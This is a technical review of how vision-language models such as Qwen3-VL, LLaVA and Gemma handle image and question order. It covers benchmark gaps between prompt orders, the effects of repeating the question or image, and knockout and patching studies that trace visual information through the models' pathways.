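Anthropic's *Vision* guide for its current Claude models recommends putting images before text, though it adds that other orders still perform well. It compares this advice to placing a long document before a question about it. The comparison fits the transcription experiment, where the same preference appeared without images.

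Google gives inconsistent advice about the order of image and text. In its *Image understanding* guide for generateContent, one of the programming interfaces to Gemini models, Google recommends placing the text after a single image. In the guide of the same name for another interface, the Interactions API, it recommends placing the text before the image. Neither guide includes measurements or a reason. Google recommended image-first order in the Gemini 2.5 period. It gave the same advice in a guide from the time of Gemini 2.0, for prompts with a single image or other media file, because Gemini "might perform better" that way. The generateContent guide also has an example with two images in which the question comes first.

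Gan and colleagues report that the developers of most leading open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, also recommend putting the image first. This is a reasonable default for writing prompts, but it is weak evidence about how the models work internally, because developers who train mostly on image-first data would have reason to recommend that order even if another could work equally well.

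### Three causes in one swap

Swapping the order keeps the image and the words the same, so the gap can't come from a harder question or a different picture, but the swap does change three things at once.

When the question comes before the image, image tokens can attend to the question, which makes question-conditioned encoding possible. Question tokens can no longer attend to the image, so they can't carry image information to the answer position. Only the answer position and the few formatting tokens after the image can still attend to the image.

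Swapping the order also changes the distance between the question and the answer. In Fujisawa's prompts, the question lies within the last 18 positions. Moving it ahead of the image would put all 196 image tokens between the question and the answer, and a larger image would add hundreds more. The model would then have to retrieve the question and the options from much further back.

The third change is in how familiar the order is to the model. Gan and colleagues attribute the preference for image-first order largely to training data in which images usually come first. They tried to correct this by training both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on additional interleaved image-text data. The effect on question-first accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 5.9, and the 7B model gained only 1.6 on MMStar. This is some evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. However, interleaved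 documents may contain few complete questions followed by an image, so training on them may give a model little practice with question-first prompts.

If the three effects simply add up, the gap in accuracy is

$$A_{IF} - A_{QF} = D + F - V,$$

where $D$ is the loss from distance, $F$ the loss from unfamiliarity and $V$ the net benefit of the change in what tokens can see. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar, the gap is 19.0 points. That is compatible with a benefit of 5 points from visibility and 24 points of other losses, and equally with a visibility loss of 5 points and 14 points of other losses. Even the sign of $V$ is unknown. The swap shows that current models gain too little from seeing the question early to make up for its costs, but it cannot show that question-conditioned encoding is useless.

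Separating the causes requires changing one at a time. Repeating the question after the image puts a copy close to the answer and lets the question tokens carry image information to it, while the image tokens can still attend to the first copy. Attention knockout can instead block the image tokens from attending to an earlier question without moving any tokens. If accuracy then falls, attending to the question was helping, and if it rises, attending to the question was partly responsible for the errors.

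## What changes inside the model when the question comes first

A question-first prompt can fail at encoding or at readout. At encoding, the early question may not improve how well the image tokens describe the picture, and may even make them worse. At readout, the image tokens may be fine, but the answer position may fail to use a question that now comes before the image. Abhinandan and colleagues tried to distinguish these failures by measuring both stages in the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They conclude that the early question steers what the image tokens represent, and that the failure lies in readout. They have strong evidence that the image tokens change, but weaker evidence that the change helps and that readout alone causes the failure.

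### Order effects in five models

The main benchmark, NaturalBench, has 1,900 groups, each with two images and two questions that apply to both. The correct answer changes with the image and with the question, so a model that ignores either one gets only two of the four image-question pairs right. Group accuracy is the share of groups in which the model answers all four pairs correctly. Winoground has 400 groups with a similar design, and POPE has 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The table shows how many points each model loses when the question comes first.

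| Model | NaturalBench (groups) | POPE (questions) | Winoground (groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Group accuracy, which requires all four answers to be right, magnifies small differences. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 79.2% of individual NaturalBench pairs correctly with the image first and 75.3% with the question first, a gap of 3.9 points. The gap in group accuracy is 8.1 points.

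LLaVA-1.5 answers "Yes" to every question when the question comes before the image. It therefore scores exactly 50% on POPE, compared with 87.1% when the image comes first, and gets no complete group right on the other two benchmarks. Because it has stopped doing the task, the large gap between the two orders is weak evidence about how well it perceives images.

Gemma-3-27B shows no significant gap on any of the three benchmarks. It is the largest of the five models and the only one whose image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so Abhinandan and colleagues could not tell whether size or attention explains the exception. In *Replay Before You Reply* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 12 other benchmarks, where Gemma-3-27B's average accuracy fell from 56.2% to 52.0%. The 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions, which have the same attention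 pattern, lost about 2.5 points each. Bidirectional attention within the image therefore does not remove the gap. Size has no consistent effect either, since the loss shrinks from 6.3 points in the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to 2.3 in the largest but grows with size in Gemma. The exception seems to depend on the benchmark. Most of the 12 benchmarks include lists of answer options, which give the model more text to retrieve from before the image than a short yes-or-no question does.

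### How the image tokens change

Abhinandan and colleagues compared the image's states at layer 18, halfway through Qwen3-VL-8B, with the states for the image alone. When the image comes first, the average cosine similarity is 0.91, below 1 because of the system prompt. When the question comes first, the average falls to 0.86, and the most affected patches fall to 0.62.

A second test used one photograph of a living room, with a football match on the television and a sleeping cat. The two questions were "What sport is on TV?" and "What is the cat doing?" With the image first, the image states under the two questions were identical at every layer, as the causal mask requires. With the question first, the model encoded the photograph differently for each question, and the similarity between the image states fell with depth, reaching 0.825 at the last layer.

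Most of this change is the same whichever question comes first. Let $b$ be the baseline state at an image position and $h(q)$ the state after question $q$, so that the question's effect is $e_q = h(q) - b$. The effects of the two questions were 92–96% the same, and only about 5% depended on which question was used. Each effect was spread across the whole picture and was no stronger on the patches showing the object in question, the television or the cat. Abhinandan and colleagues present this as an illustration from a single image, but it suggests that the drop from 0.91 to 0.86 mostly reflects the presence of some question before the image. The small question-specific part could still matter for the answer.

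The logit lens makes the change easier to read. In one example, the question is whether an adult is chasing a child. With the image first, the relevant patches decode to words such as "boy" and "running". With the question first, they decode to "chase", "adult" and "ahead", yet the model answers incorrectly. Abhinandan and colleagues take the change in decoded words as a sign that the question steered perception toward the relevant concepts.

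Copying could produce the same result. The question contains "adult", "child" and a form of "chase", and the image tokens can attend to these words. A patch that decodes to "chase" may have picked up the word without any better evidence of a chase. Questions about absent objects would help distinguish copying from better visual evidence. If patches in pictures without a dog began to decode to "dog" whenever the question mentioned one, the early question would be adding its own words to the image representation.

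In the living-room photograph, words about the cat were 8.6 times as concentrated on the cat as elsewhere, and words about sport and television were 5.4 times as concentrated on the screen. But the objects also stood out when the model received only the image. Adding the question changed the probabilities of these words, but Abhinandan and colleagues report only the size of the change because its direction was not stable. Asking about the cat did not reliably make words about the cat more probable at the cat's patches. The logit lens is also approximate, because training does not fit the output matrix to intermediate layers or image positions.

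### What the answer position reads

For the readout measurements, Abhinandan and colleagues selected 150 yes-or-no questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly only when the image came first. The answer position's peak attention to the question across the layers fell from 0.148 with the image first to 0.068 with the question first, while its attention to the image rose from 0.094 to 0.237.

They also used the logit lens to follow the probability of the correct answer through the layers. It ended at 0.85 with the image first and 0.14 with the question first. The model settled early on a wrong answer in 41% of question-first cases, compared with 2% of image-first cases.

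Much of the difference in probability comes from how the questions were chosen. If the model answers a set of questions correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other, the correct answers will end with a high probability in the first order and a low one in the second, whatever the cause. The attention figures follow less directly from the selection, but they may not hold for questions where order makes no difference.

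Attention knockout is a more direct test. The test used 250 yes-or-no pairs chosen without regard to the outcome. It blocked the answer position from attending to the question, to the image or to a random stretch of the same size, in all 36 layers. In image-first order, accuracy was 58.8%. Blocking the question lowered it by 5.6 points, or 14 answers, and blocking the image had no effect. In question-first order, accuracy was 57.6%. Blocking the image lowered it by 9.6 points, or 24 answers, and blocking the question changed the number of correct answers by only one. The random blocks made almost no difference in either order.

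The causal mask accounts for much of this reversal. Question tokens can pass on information from the image only when the image comes first, so the answer position can easily do without attending directly to the image only in that order.

Blocking the question has no effect when it comes first, which is harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 75.3% of all NaturalBench pairs right with the question first, whereas ignoring the question would give it only about half. The question must therefore affect the answer by some route, although Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the question only when the question follows the image. The image tokens have attended to the question and could carry its information forward, as could the formatting tokens. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) point out that a knockout with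 no effect does not show that the information is unused, because other pathways may compensate. The direct link to an early question may be unimportant because the image tokens already contain the information from the question that is used at the answer position.

The 250 pairs are also unrepresentative of the benchmark. The model's accuracy on them is close to the 50% expected from guessing and far below its accuracy on the full benchmark. Changing the order alters accuracy by only 1.2 points, or three answers. The knockout results are therefore weak evidence about why order matters elsewhere.

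If the main problem is that the question is too far from the answer, a larger image should make it worse. Abhinandan and colleagues tested this by showing 916 images at several resolutions. The gap between the orders grew from 5 points with 64 image tokens to 8 points with 324, then leveled off. This fits their explanation, but a gap can also grow because a more legible image gives the model more accuracy to lose. They also placed two or three copies of the image after the question, which put thousands more tokens between question and answer, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to about 28%. Distance alone does not predict this result, though the extra copies may have helped in some other way that offset the effect of distance.

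### Repeating the question, then the image

A prompt can include the question both before and after the image, since the early copy may help encoding and the late copy may help readout. Abhinandan and colleagues call this question echoing. The image tokens' states are identical to those in question-first order. On the 150 selected questions, the answer position's peak attention to the question recovered to 0.144, and the final probability of the correct answer rose to 0.59.

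They also repeated the image, so the order of the prompt was image, question, image, question. The table gives group accuracy in percent. LLaVA-1.5 accepts only one image, so it has no result for the longest prompt.

| Benchmark and model | Question, image | Image, question | Question, image, question | Image, question, image, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
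| NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| NaturalBench, InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| NaturalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 | – |
| NaturalBench, Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
| Winoground, Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| Winoground, Gemma-3-27B | 21.3 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 31.8 |

Repeating the question adds almost no overhead. An average NaturalBench prompt for Qwen3-VL has 2,305 image tokens and 65 text tokens. A second copy of the question adds 28 tokens, which makes the key-value cache 1.01 times as large. A second image increases the total to 4,706 tokens and makes the cache 1.98 times as large. Attention computation during prefill grows with the square of the length, so the second image increases it to 3.94 times the original.

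The second and third columns of results best isolate the effect of the early question, because both prompts end with the question and echoing only adds a copy before the image. The extra copy raises Winoground accuracy by 5.7 points for Qwen3-VL and 4.5 for Gemma. On NaturalBench it makes no difference for Qwen3-VL, adds 2.7 points for Gemma and lowers Qwen2.5-VL's score by 8.6 points. If the early question were harmless and distance were the only problem, Qwen2.5-VL should have recovered fully. Either the changed image tokens hurt this model, or it handles the unfamiliar format badly.

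The benefits are also uneven outside these two benchmarks. On 2,000 open-ended questions about photographs from the standard VQAv2 dataset, Qwen3-VL scored 83.4% with the image first, 82.1% with the question echoed and 83.8% with the image repeated as well. On POPE, Qwen3-VL did best with the image first, but only by a fraction of a point over repeating the image.

Several variants test whether longer prompts or additional computation explain the improvement. These figures are NaturalBench group accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B.

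| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question, image | 27.0 |
| The same, with a smaller image | 25.8 |
| The same, with two or three copies of the image | 28.1 / 28.0 |
| The same, with 5, 40 or 120 padding tokens | 26.6 / 26.7 / 26.6 |
| Question, image, short cue | 29.2 |
| Question, image, question | 35.0 |
| The same, with written reasoning | 33.2 |
| Question, image, question, image | 35.4 |
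| The same, with a final question | 35.2 |
| Image, question, image, question | 37.4 |

Adding image tokens or padding does not close the gap. A short cue after the image recovers much less than the full question does, so the content of the question has to come after the image.

The prompts in the last two rows differ only in an extra question at the very start, and the one with the extra question scores 2.2 points lower. A question before the first image therefore does not help the model when one already follows each image. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the best prompt's advantage to its familiar image-first pairs.

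The second copy of the image might help because its tokens can attend to the question, or because they can draw on the whole picture, which a causal mask prevents in the first copy. Gemma's image tokens can already attend to the whole picture, yet adding the second copy raised its Winoground score from 25.3% to 31.8%, so access to the whole picture cannot be the only source of the gain. In Qwen3-VL, reversing or shuffling the patches of the second copy made little difference.

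### Repetition without images

Language models also benefit from repetition when the prompt contains no image, so an improvement from echoing is not in itself evidence of better vision. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated entire text prompts for seven commercial models. Repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none, at a threshold where chance would produce about seven such differences. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question. In a task designed to show the effect, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Repeating it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length did not help.

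In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) found that repeating only the question had no significant effect. They tested five models on reading-comprehension prompts that contained the question one, three or five times, and the largest gain was 6 points. Placing the question both before and after the passage was no better than placing it only after. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 56% on one dataset with the question in both places and 58% with it only at the end.

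The difference in what they repeated may explain why the results disagree. Repeating the whole prompt gives the model a second copy of the passage whose tokens can attend to both the question and the complete first copy. Repeating the question after the passage leaves the passage's representation unchanged. With the question on both sides of the passage, the passage tokens can attend to the question, much as image tokens can in question echoing, but this did not help on average. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), however, found that repeating the question improved performance on reasoning problems, except in some tests with an early version of ChatGPT. In such problems the question often contains all the information, so repeating it amounts to repeating the whole prompt.

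A complete second copy may be unnecessary. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) appended only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict. This kept most of the benefit of full repetition with 59.4% of its cache. For images, Zhang and colleagues found that a second copy with a quarter of the tokens worked as well as a full one.

In text-only models, written reasoning removes most of the benefit of repeating the prompt. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition won five comparisons, lost one and tied 22. They note that written reasoning often begins by restating the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, allowing reasoning reduced the gain for the text model Qwen2.5-32B from 3.1 points to 0.7. For the corresponding vision-language model, the gain from repeating both image and question stayed about the same, at 1.3 points with direct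 answers and 1.4 with reasoning allowed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds text after the image but cannot revise the image tokens, whereas a second copy of the image provides new ones.

### Does the early question improve perception?

The similarity measurements show that question-first prompts change the image tokens, but not that the change improves perception. Showing that would require finding more accurate information about the relevant part of the picture in the changed tokens, or showing that those tokens lead to better answers when everything else stays the same. The image states also shifted, and Winoground accuracy rose by 3.8 points, when Abhinandan and colleagues moved the generic system prompt, which contained nothing about the question, from after the image to before it.

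Zhang and colleagues come closer to a fair test. They first placed the question both before and after a single image, as in question echoing, in three models. Average accuracy on the 12 benchmarks was lower than with the ordinary image-first prompt for all three: 64.0% against 64.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 62.5% against 62.8% for MiniCPM-o 4.5, and 46.8% against 50.5% for Gemma-3-12B. Gemma had scored 47.9% with the question only before the image, so repeating the question next to the answer recovered none of the lost accuracy. This contradicts the idea that the failure always lies in readout.

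They then compared two prompts with the same content and length. One contains both copies of the image followed by both copies of the question, and the other alternates them. The second copy of the image can attend to all of the first in both prompts, but it can attend to the question only in the alternating one. The alternating prompt scored higher by 1.15 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 0.46 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.31 for MiniCPM-o 4.5, averaged over six benchmarks. The two smaller gains are about the size of the sampling error that Zhang and colleagues estimate for their 12-benchmark averages. The comparison suggests that question-conditioned encoding helps slightly, at least when the model also has an earlier copy of the image encoded without the question.

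A knockout test on 447 logic puzzles is consistent with this. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 59.3% when the image and question were repeated, and 55.9% when the second image could not attend to the first image or the question. Because the test blocked both at once, it does not show how much the question contributed.

Some of the gain from repeating the image does not depend on the content of the second copy. Zhang and colleagues replaced that copy with a plain white image, and MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 1.1 points higher on seven reasoning benchmarks than it did with the real copy. They found that the blank image's tokens store information from the earlier image and question, which later tokens can use. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did not benefit from the blank image in this way. So although the padding test by Abhinandan and colleagues rules out text padding as a remedy for Qwen3-VL, it does not rule out a benefit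 from extra image positions.

How much a model gains from these prompts also depends on its training. Zhang and colleagues took a version of LLaVA-OneVision trained only on single images and continued training it in two ways on the same examples. With the ordinary format, its average score rose from 48.5% to 49.0%. With the image and question repeated in both training and testing, it rose from 47.7% to 49.7%. After 5,000 training steps, repetition had gone from scoring slightly below the ordinary format to slightly above it, although the lead varied between checkpoints and each format was trained only once. Current models may therefore underuse question-conditioned image tokens partly because their training did little to encourage using them.

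## Interventions that trace visual information to the answer

When the image comes before the question, visual information can reach the answer position directly from the image tokens (the direct pathway) or through the question tokens (the text-mediated pathway). Since 2024, several groups have intervened inside models to find out which pathway they use. Their early results conflicted, largely because the groups used different tasks and tested for different things.

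### The early disagreement

Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA 1.5 about single objects in photographs, with questions such as "What is on the bed?" They replaced the image tokens covering the object and those immediately around it, about 33 of the 576, with an average image token. This made 87% of the previously correct answers wrong, while replacing 40 random tokens changed none. Most of the information about an object is therefore in the tokens at its location in the image.

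They then used attention knockout on 100 hand-written questions. Blocking the answer position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbors had no effect in the first ten layers. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82% of its original level, and blocking it in all layers reduced accuracy to 67%. They concluded that the model reads object information directly in its middle and late layers. But the model kept two thirds of its original accuracy even with all layers blocked, so it must also have had another source of information. The answer position could still attend to the rest of the image and to the question tokens.

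Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question about photographs, with an average of 920 questions per type, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They blocked attention links in nine neighboring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer, $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities before and after blocking.

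In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, blocking the answer position from attending to the image tokens made almost no difference for five of the six question types. Blocking it from attending to the question tokens lowered the probability by up to 30% for questions such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image tokens had the largest effect, cutting the probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers, and by about 21% around the tenth layer for four of the types.

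Zhang and colleagues also separated the image tokens that show objects named in the question from the other image tokens. The early drop came mainly from the other tokens, and the later one from the tokens showing the named objects. In their account, the question tokens first receive general information about the scene, then details of the relevant objects, and the combined information passes from the question tokens to the answer position.

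A third group found the same early transfer in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025, *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*). Blocking attention from the question tokens to the image tokens changed the predictions most when the block covered the first five layers. In the deeper layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, however, blocking attention among the image tokens had more effect than blocking attention from the question to the image. Changing the image tokens that late can affect the answer only if some later position still attends to them, so this result is hard to reconcile with a purely text-mediated account.

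Kaduri and colleagues tested full descriptions rather than short answers. They gave 80 photographs to InternVL2-76B with the instruction "describe the image" and compared the lists of objects it named with and without a knockout. They scored the comparison with F1, which is 1 if the two lists match and 0 if they share nothing. In practice the maximum was about 0.8, because the language model that compared the lists did not always identify objects consistently.

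When the generated words could not attend to the image tokens, visual information could reach them only through the instruction, and the score was 0.4. The descriptions still mentioned the main objects, such as a pigeon or a cat in a sink, but omitted a bagel, a smartphone and a tube of toothpaste. The score was zero when the instruction tokens could not attend to the image instead, even though the generated words could still attend to every image token.

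That score of zero may not measure how much visual detail the instruction tokens normally supply. In the published examples, the model produced an apology and a statement that it could not describe images. It may attempt a description only when the instruction tokens carry some sign that an image is present.

Kaduri and colleagues built condensed contexts for follow-up questions. On yes-or-no questions, the model reached 61% accuracy with only the stored instruction tokens and 62% with only the 2% of image tokens that received the most attention. With both, it reached 77%, compared with 85% for the complete input and 50% for guessing. The instruction tokens hold a rough summary of the scene, and the model gets finer details from the image tokens.

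### Paired images show which pathway a model uses

Salazar and colleagues pointed out that these studies relied mostly on knockouts. They used causal patching instead, on three tasks:

- Recognition asks what an object is, for example "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
- Spatial relations asks where one object is in relation to another.
- Localization asks where an object is in the image.

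Each task had 400 synthetic images of colored shapes on a white background, along with natural photographs (146 for recognition, 1,846 for relations and 3,407 for localization). The main model was Qwen3-VL-4B.

The method needs pairs of images for which the same question has different answers. In the synthetic pairs, only the feature being asked about changes. For example, a circle becomes a square of the same color in the same place. For relations and localization in photographs, the researchers flipped the image horizontally, which turns "left" into "right". For recognition, they paired photographs of different objects. They used only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images.

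They then copied hidden states from the donor run into the recipient run, at the image tokens, the question tokens or the answer position. The restoration score measures how far the patch moves the model toward the donor's answer $\tilde{y}$:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{recipient}}(\tilde{y})}{P_{\text{donor}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{recipient}}(\tilde{y})}.$$

For example, suppose the donor image shows a square and the recipient image a circle. If "square" has a probability of 0.02 in the recipient run, 0.92 in the donor run and 0.65 after the patch, the score is 0.63/0.90 = 0.7. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the image.

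In the simplest version, the researchers replaced the question tokens' states in every layer, so that the image tokens supported one answer and the question tokens supported the other. For spatial relations, the model gave the answer supported by the question tokens in 98% of synthetic pairs and 91% of natural ones. For recognition, it gave the answer supported by the image tokens in all synthetic pairs and 97% of natural ones.

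Salazar and colleagues patched Qwen3-VL-4B one layer at a time. For relations, the answer changed when they replaced the image tokens in early layers, the question tokens in middle layers, or the answer position in late layers. Replacing the image tokens made no difference once the question tokens contained the relation. For recognition, patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer, while patching the image tokens changed the answer until late in the model. They conclude that the model uses the text-mediated pathway for relations and the direct pathway for recognition.

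In the localization task, the model followed the image tokens in every synthetic pair but the question tokens in 90% of natural ones. A photograph usually contains several objects, so the model may have to find the right one before it can report its position, whereas a synthetic image contains only one shape. The synthetic task is also slightly odd because the accuracy measure considered only "top", "bottom", "left" and "right", but the model's most likely word was "center" in 184 of 400 unmodified runs. LLaVA 1.5, however, used the text-mediated pathway for both kinds of picture.

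The wording of the prompt can change the pathway too. When the prompt listed the possible answers ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle"), patching the question tokens began to change the answers to recognition questions. Perhaps the model compares each option with the image at the tokens that name it. Four paraphrases of the relations and localization questions did not change the main pathway.

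This helps explain the earlier disagreement. Three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used contain two options, such as "wood or metal", and offering options favors the text-mediated pathway. They saw a slight direct flow in only one type, which asks for an attribute without offering options. Neo and colleagues, who found direct reading, asked open questions about what an object was.

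The pattern also holds across sizes of Qwen3-VL. For relations in natural pictures, the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions followed the question tokens in about 99% of pairs. The weakest result was 79.5%, for the 8-billion-parameter version on synthetic relations.

### Why knockout and patching disagree

Salazar and colleagues also ran knockouts on the same model and tasks, blocking each set of links in all layers. In another test, they replaced the image with random noise and patched in the question tokens from a run with the real image, so that only those tokens contained information about it. The first column of the table gives the share of answers that followed patched question tokens, the next two give changes in accuracy in percentage points, and the last gives accuracy with the noise image.

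| Task and images | Followed question tokens (%) | Answer position blocked from image | Question tokens blocked from image | Accuracy with noise image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 | 81.9 |
| Relations, synthetic | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 100.0 |
| Relations, natural | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 | 94.9 |
| Localization, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
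| Localization, natural | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 | 95.8 |

For recognition, the model normally reads the image tokens directly, but blocking attention to them does not impair recognition. The noise test shows that the question tokens also contain enough information to identify the object, although the model usually does not use it. When a knockout removes the image tokens from the answer position's attention, the softmax spreads their weight over the remaining positions, including the question tokens, and the model can get the answer from those.

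In the circle example, both the image tokens and the question tokens hold information that points to "circle". Cutting one link leaves the other source intact, so the answer stays the same. Patching makes the two sources point to different answers, so the model's output shows which source it relies on. With a noise image, only the question tokens point to an answer.

Knockout tests whether the model can answer without a link (necessity), patching between paired images tests whether it relies on certain states in an ordinary run (use), and the noise test addresses whether those states could support the answer alone (sufficiency). When Qwen3-VL-4B performs recognition, it relies on the direct pathway, although it can answer without that pathway. The question tokens could also support the answer alone, but the model does not rely on them in an ordinary run.

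Rerouting also seems to work in the other direction. On synthetic relations, 98% of answers followed the question tokens, but blocking those tokens from the image lowered performance by only 10.5 points, because the model usually found the relation another way. On natural relations, the same block lowered performance by 34.9 points, so the fallback works less well in more complicated pictures.

Salazar and colleagues left the formatting tokens between the question and the answer position out of both the patches and the knockouts, so these tokens could still carry information forward from the image or the question. This may be why blocking the answer position from attending to the question tokens had little effect, even on relations. The pathway identified as direct could also pass through a formatting token. Blocking several routes at once would show how much of the fallback goes through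 these tokens.

Patching and knockout gave very different results for LLaVA 1.5 on synthetic recognition. Patching favored the image tokens, as it did in the other models, yet blocking the question tokens from the image lowered accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the level without any image. These results are compatible if the question tokens must take in some information from the image for the model to work normally, even though they don't supply the shape itself. Patching replaces one normal state with another, whereas a knockout leaves question tokens that have never had access to an image, much as in the refusals that Kaduri and colleagues saw. This may also partly explain why earlier knockouts in LLaVA models made the text-mediated pathway look indispensable.

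Patching also creates a conflict between image and question tokens that no real input contains. If the image tokens influenced the answer position slightly more than the question tokens did, the answer might follow the image every time, and the share of answers would not show the text's contribution. This is unlikely for open recognition questions, because the restoration scores measure partial shifts in probability and stayed at zero when the question tokens changed.

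These experiments cover three simple tasks with single-word answers, in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The natural recognition result rests on only 61 pairs. The experiments used only correctly answered pairs, so the results may not apply to errors. In a partial test of longer answers, Salazar and colleagues supplied the beginning of a sentence, such as "The circle is located at the", and found the same pathways at the next word. A full description may mix these pathways, as the results from InternVL2-76B suggest.

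### Spatial questions: object words and image columns

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent position. They asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about a photograph and its mirror image, then swapped hidden states between the two runs. Swapping the hidden states at the image tokens changed the answer in early layers, and swapping those at all the text tokens changed it in later layers. Swapping only those at the words for the objects, such as "dog", changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers.

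They concluded that the model attaches an object's location to the word for that object in the question. To isolate this information, they placed objects at each point of a four-by-four grid and recorded the hidden state of the object's word. Let $\phi(i,j)$ be that state when the object is at point $(i,j)$, and $\bar{\phi}$ its average over all 16 points. The difference

$$\Delta(i,j) = \phi(i,j) - \bar{\phi}$$

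removes most of what is specific to the object and leaves its position. Averaged over many objects, it gives what they call a spatial ID.

If the model uses these IDs, changing one should change where the model places the object. Kang and colleagues tested this in 11 models by taking the ID most likely to reverse the model's preference between "left" and "right" and adding it to the model's state at the object's word. This reversed the preference in a median of about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same size did so in 29.5%, so part of the effect comes simply from disturbing the state. The difference is good evidence that the position stored at the word affects the answer.

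Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found a larger role for the image tokens. Their simplest images show three colored squares in a row, and the question asks for the color of the square to the left or right of the middle one. In the 28-layer Qwen2-VL-7B, they patched the answer position with activations from a run with different colors and a different direction.

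Suppose the correct square is the first one in the recipient image, which is red, and the third one in the donor image, which is black. The third square in the recipient image is blue. The answer should become "black" if the patched state carries the color, and "blue" if it carries only the square's place in the row.

Patches in layers 0 to 19 left the answer at "red", patches in layers 20 to 22 changed it to "blue", and patches in later layers changed it to "black". The answer position therefore receives the location of the right square first and its color a few layers later.

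To find where position information came from, Cui and colleagues swapped image tokens on the left with tokens on the right. They used squares of matching colors so that only the position information changed. Swapping whole vertical strips, including the background, switched the answer to the wrong square at every layer up to 24. Swapping only the squares' own tokens had no reliable effect. So an object's identity may be concentrated at its own tokens, as Neo and colleagues found, while its position may be spread over the background around it.

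Much of this position information comes from the vision encoder. Removing it from the image tokens lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares from 100% to 60% (chance is 33%). The language model made up part of the loss by building its own representation of the order in layers 11 to 20. Pixtral-12B was an exception. Its language model seemed to construct the order itself, using little position information from the encoder, and Pixtral-12B answered only 55% of the questions about the squares correctly.

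In photographs, strengthening the position signal in all image tokens corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's spatial errors, compared with 13.1% for random directions. Both figures use the best strength for each item, chosen after seeing the results. With a strength fixed in advance on other examples, the method corrected 18 of 52 errors (35%), compared with 17% for random directions.

Salazar and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to their tasks. In one, the model has to name a relation between two objects, and in the other it has to name a color, which they count as recognition. But the color question also contains a relation, which the model has to use to work out which square is meant. The order of events at the answer position would fit a combination of the pathways, in which the model identifies the square at the question tokens and then transfers its color from the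 image tokens to the answer position. A question about the color of panel B could work the same way, with the model using the label instead of a relation to identify the panel.

### Models that send the image through one token

In some models, most visual information takes neither of these routes. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared six models that place a special end-of-image token between the image and the text. Two of them, Chameleon and Emu3, learned from images and text from the start and can generate both. The other four (LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U) build on an existing language model.

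The researchers showed the models 10,000 pictures of animals and looked for tokens whose hidden states revealed the species. For each picture, they found the 30 others with the most similar hidden states at a given token position and measured the share that showed the same species. In the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, this share rose above 40% at the end-of-image token, while the image tokens gradually lost the information after about the tenth layer. In LLaVA-OneVision, the share stayed above 40% at the image tokens and fell below 10% at the end-of-image token.

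Knockouts confirmed the difference. In Chameleon and Emu3, blocking the text's attention to the single end-of-image token damaged captions more than blocking its attention to all the image tokens. Patching in that token's states from another picture also changed what the models wrote about the image. The knockout and patching results agree here because these models had no fallback like the one in Qwen3-VL.

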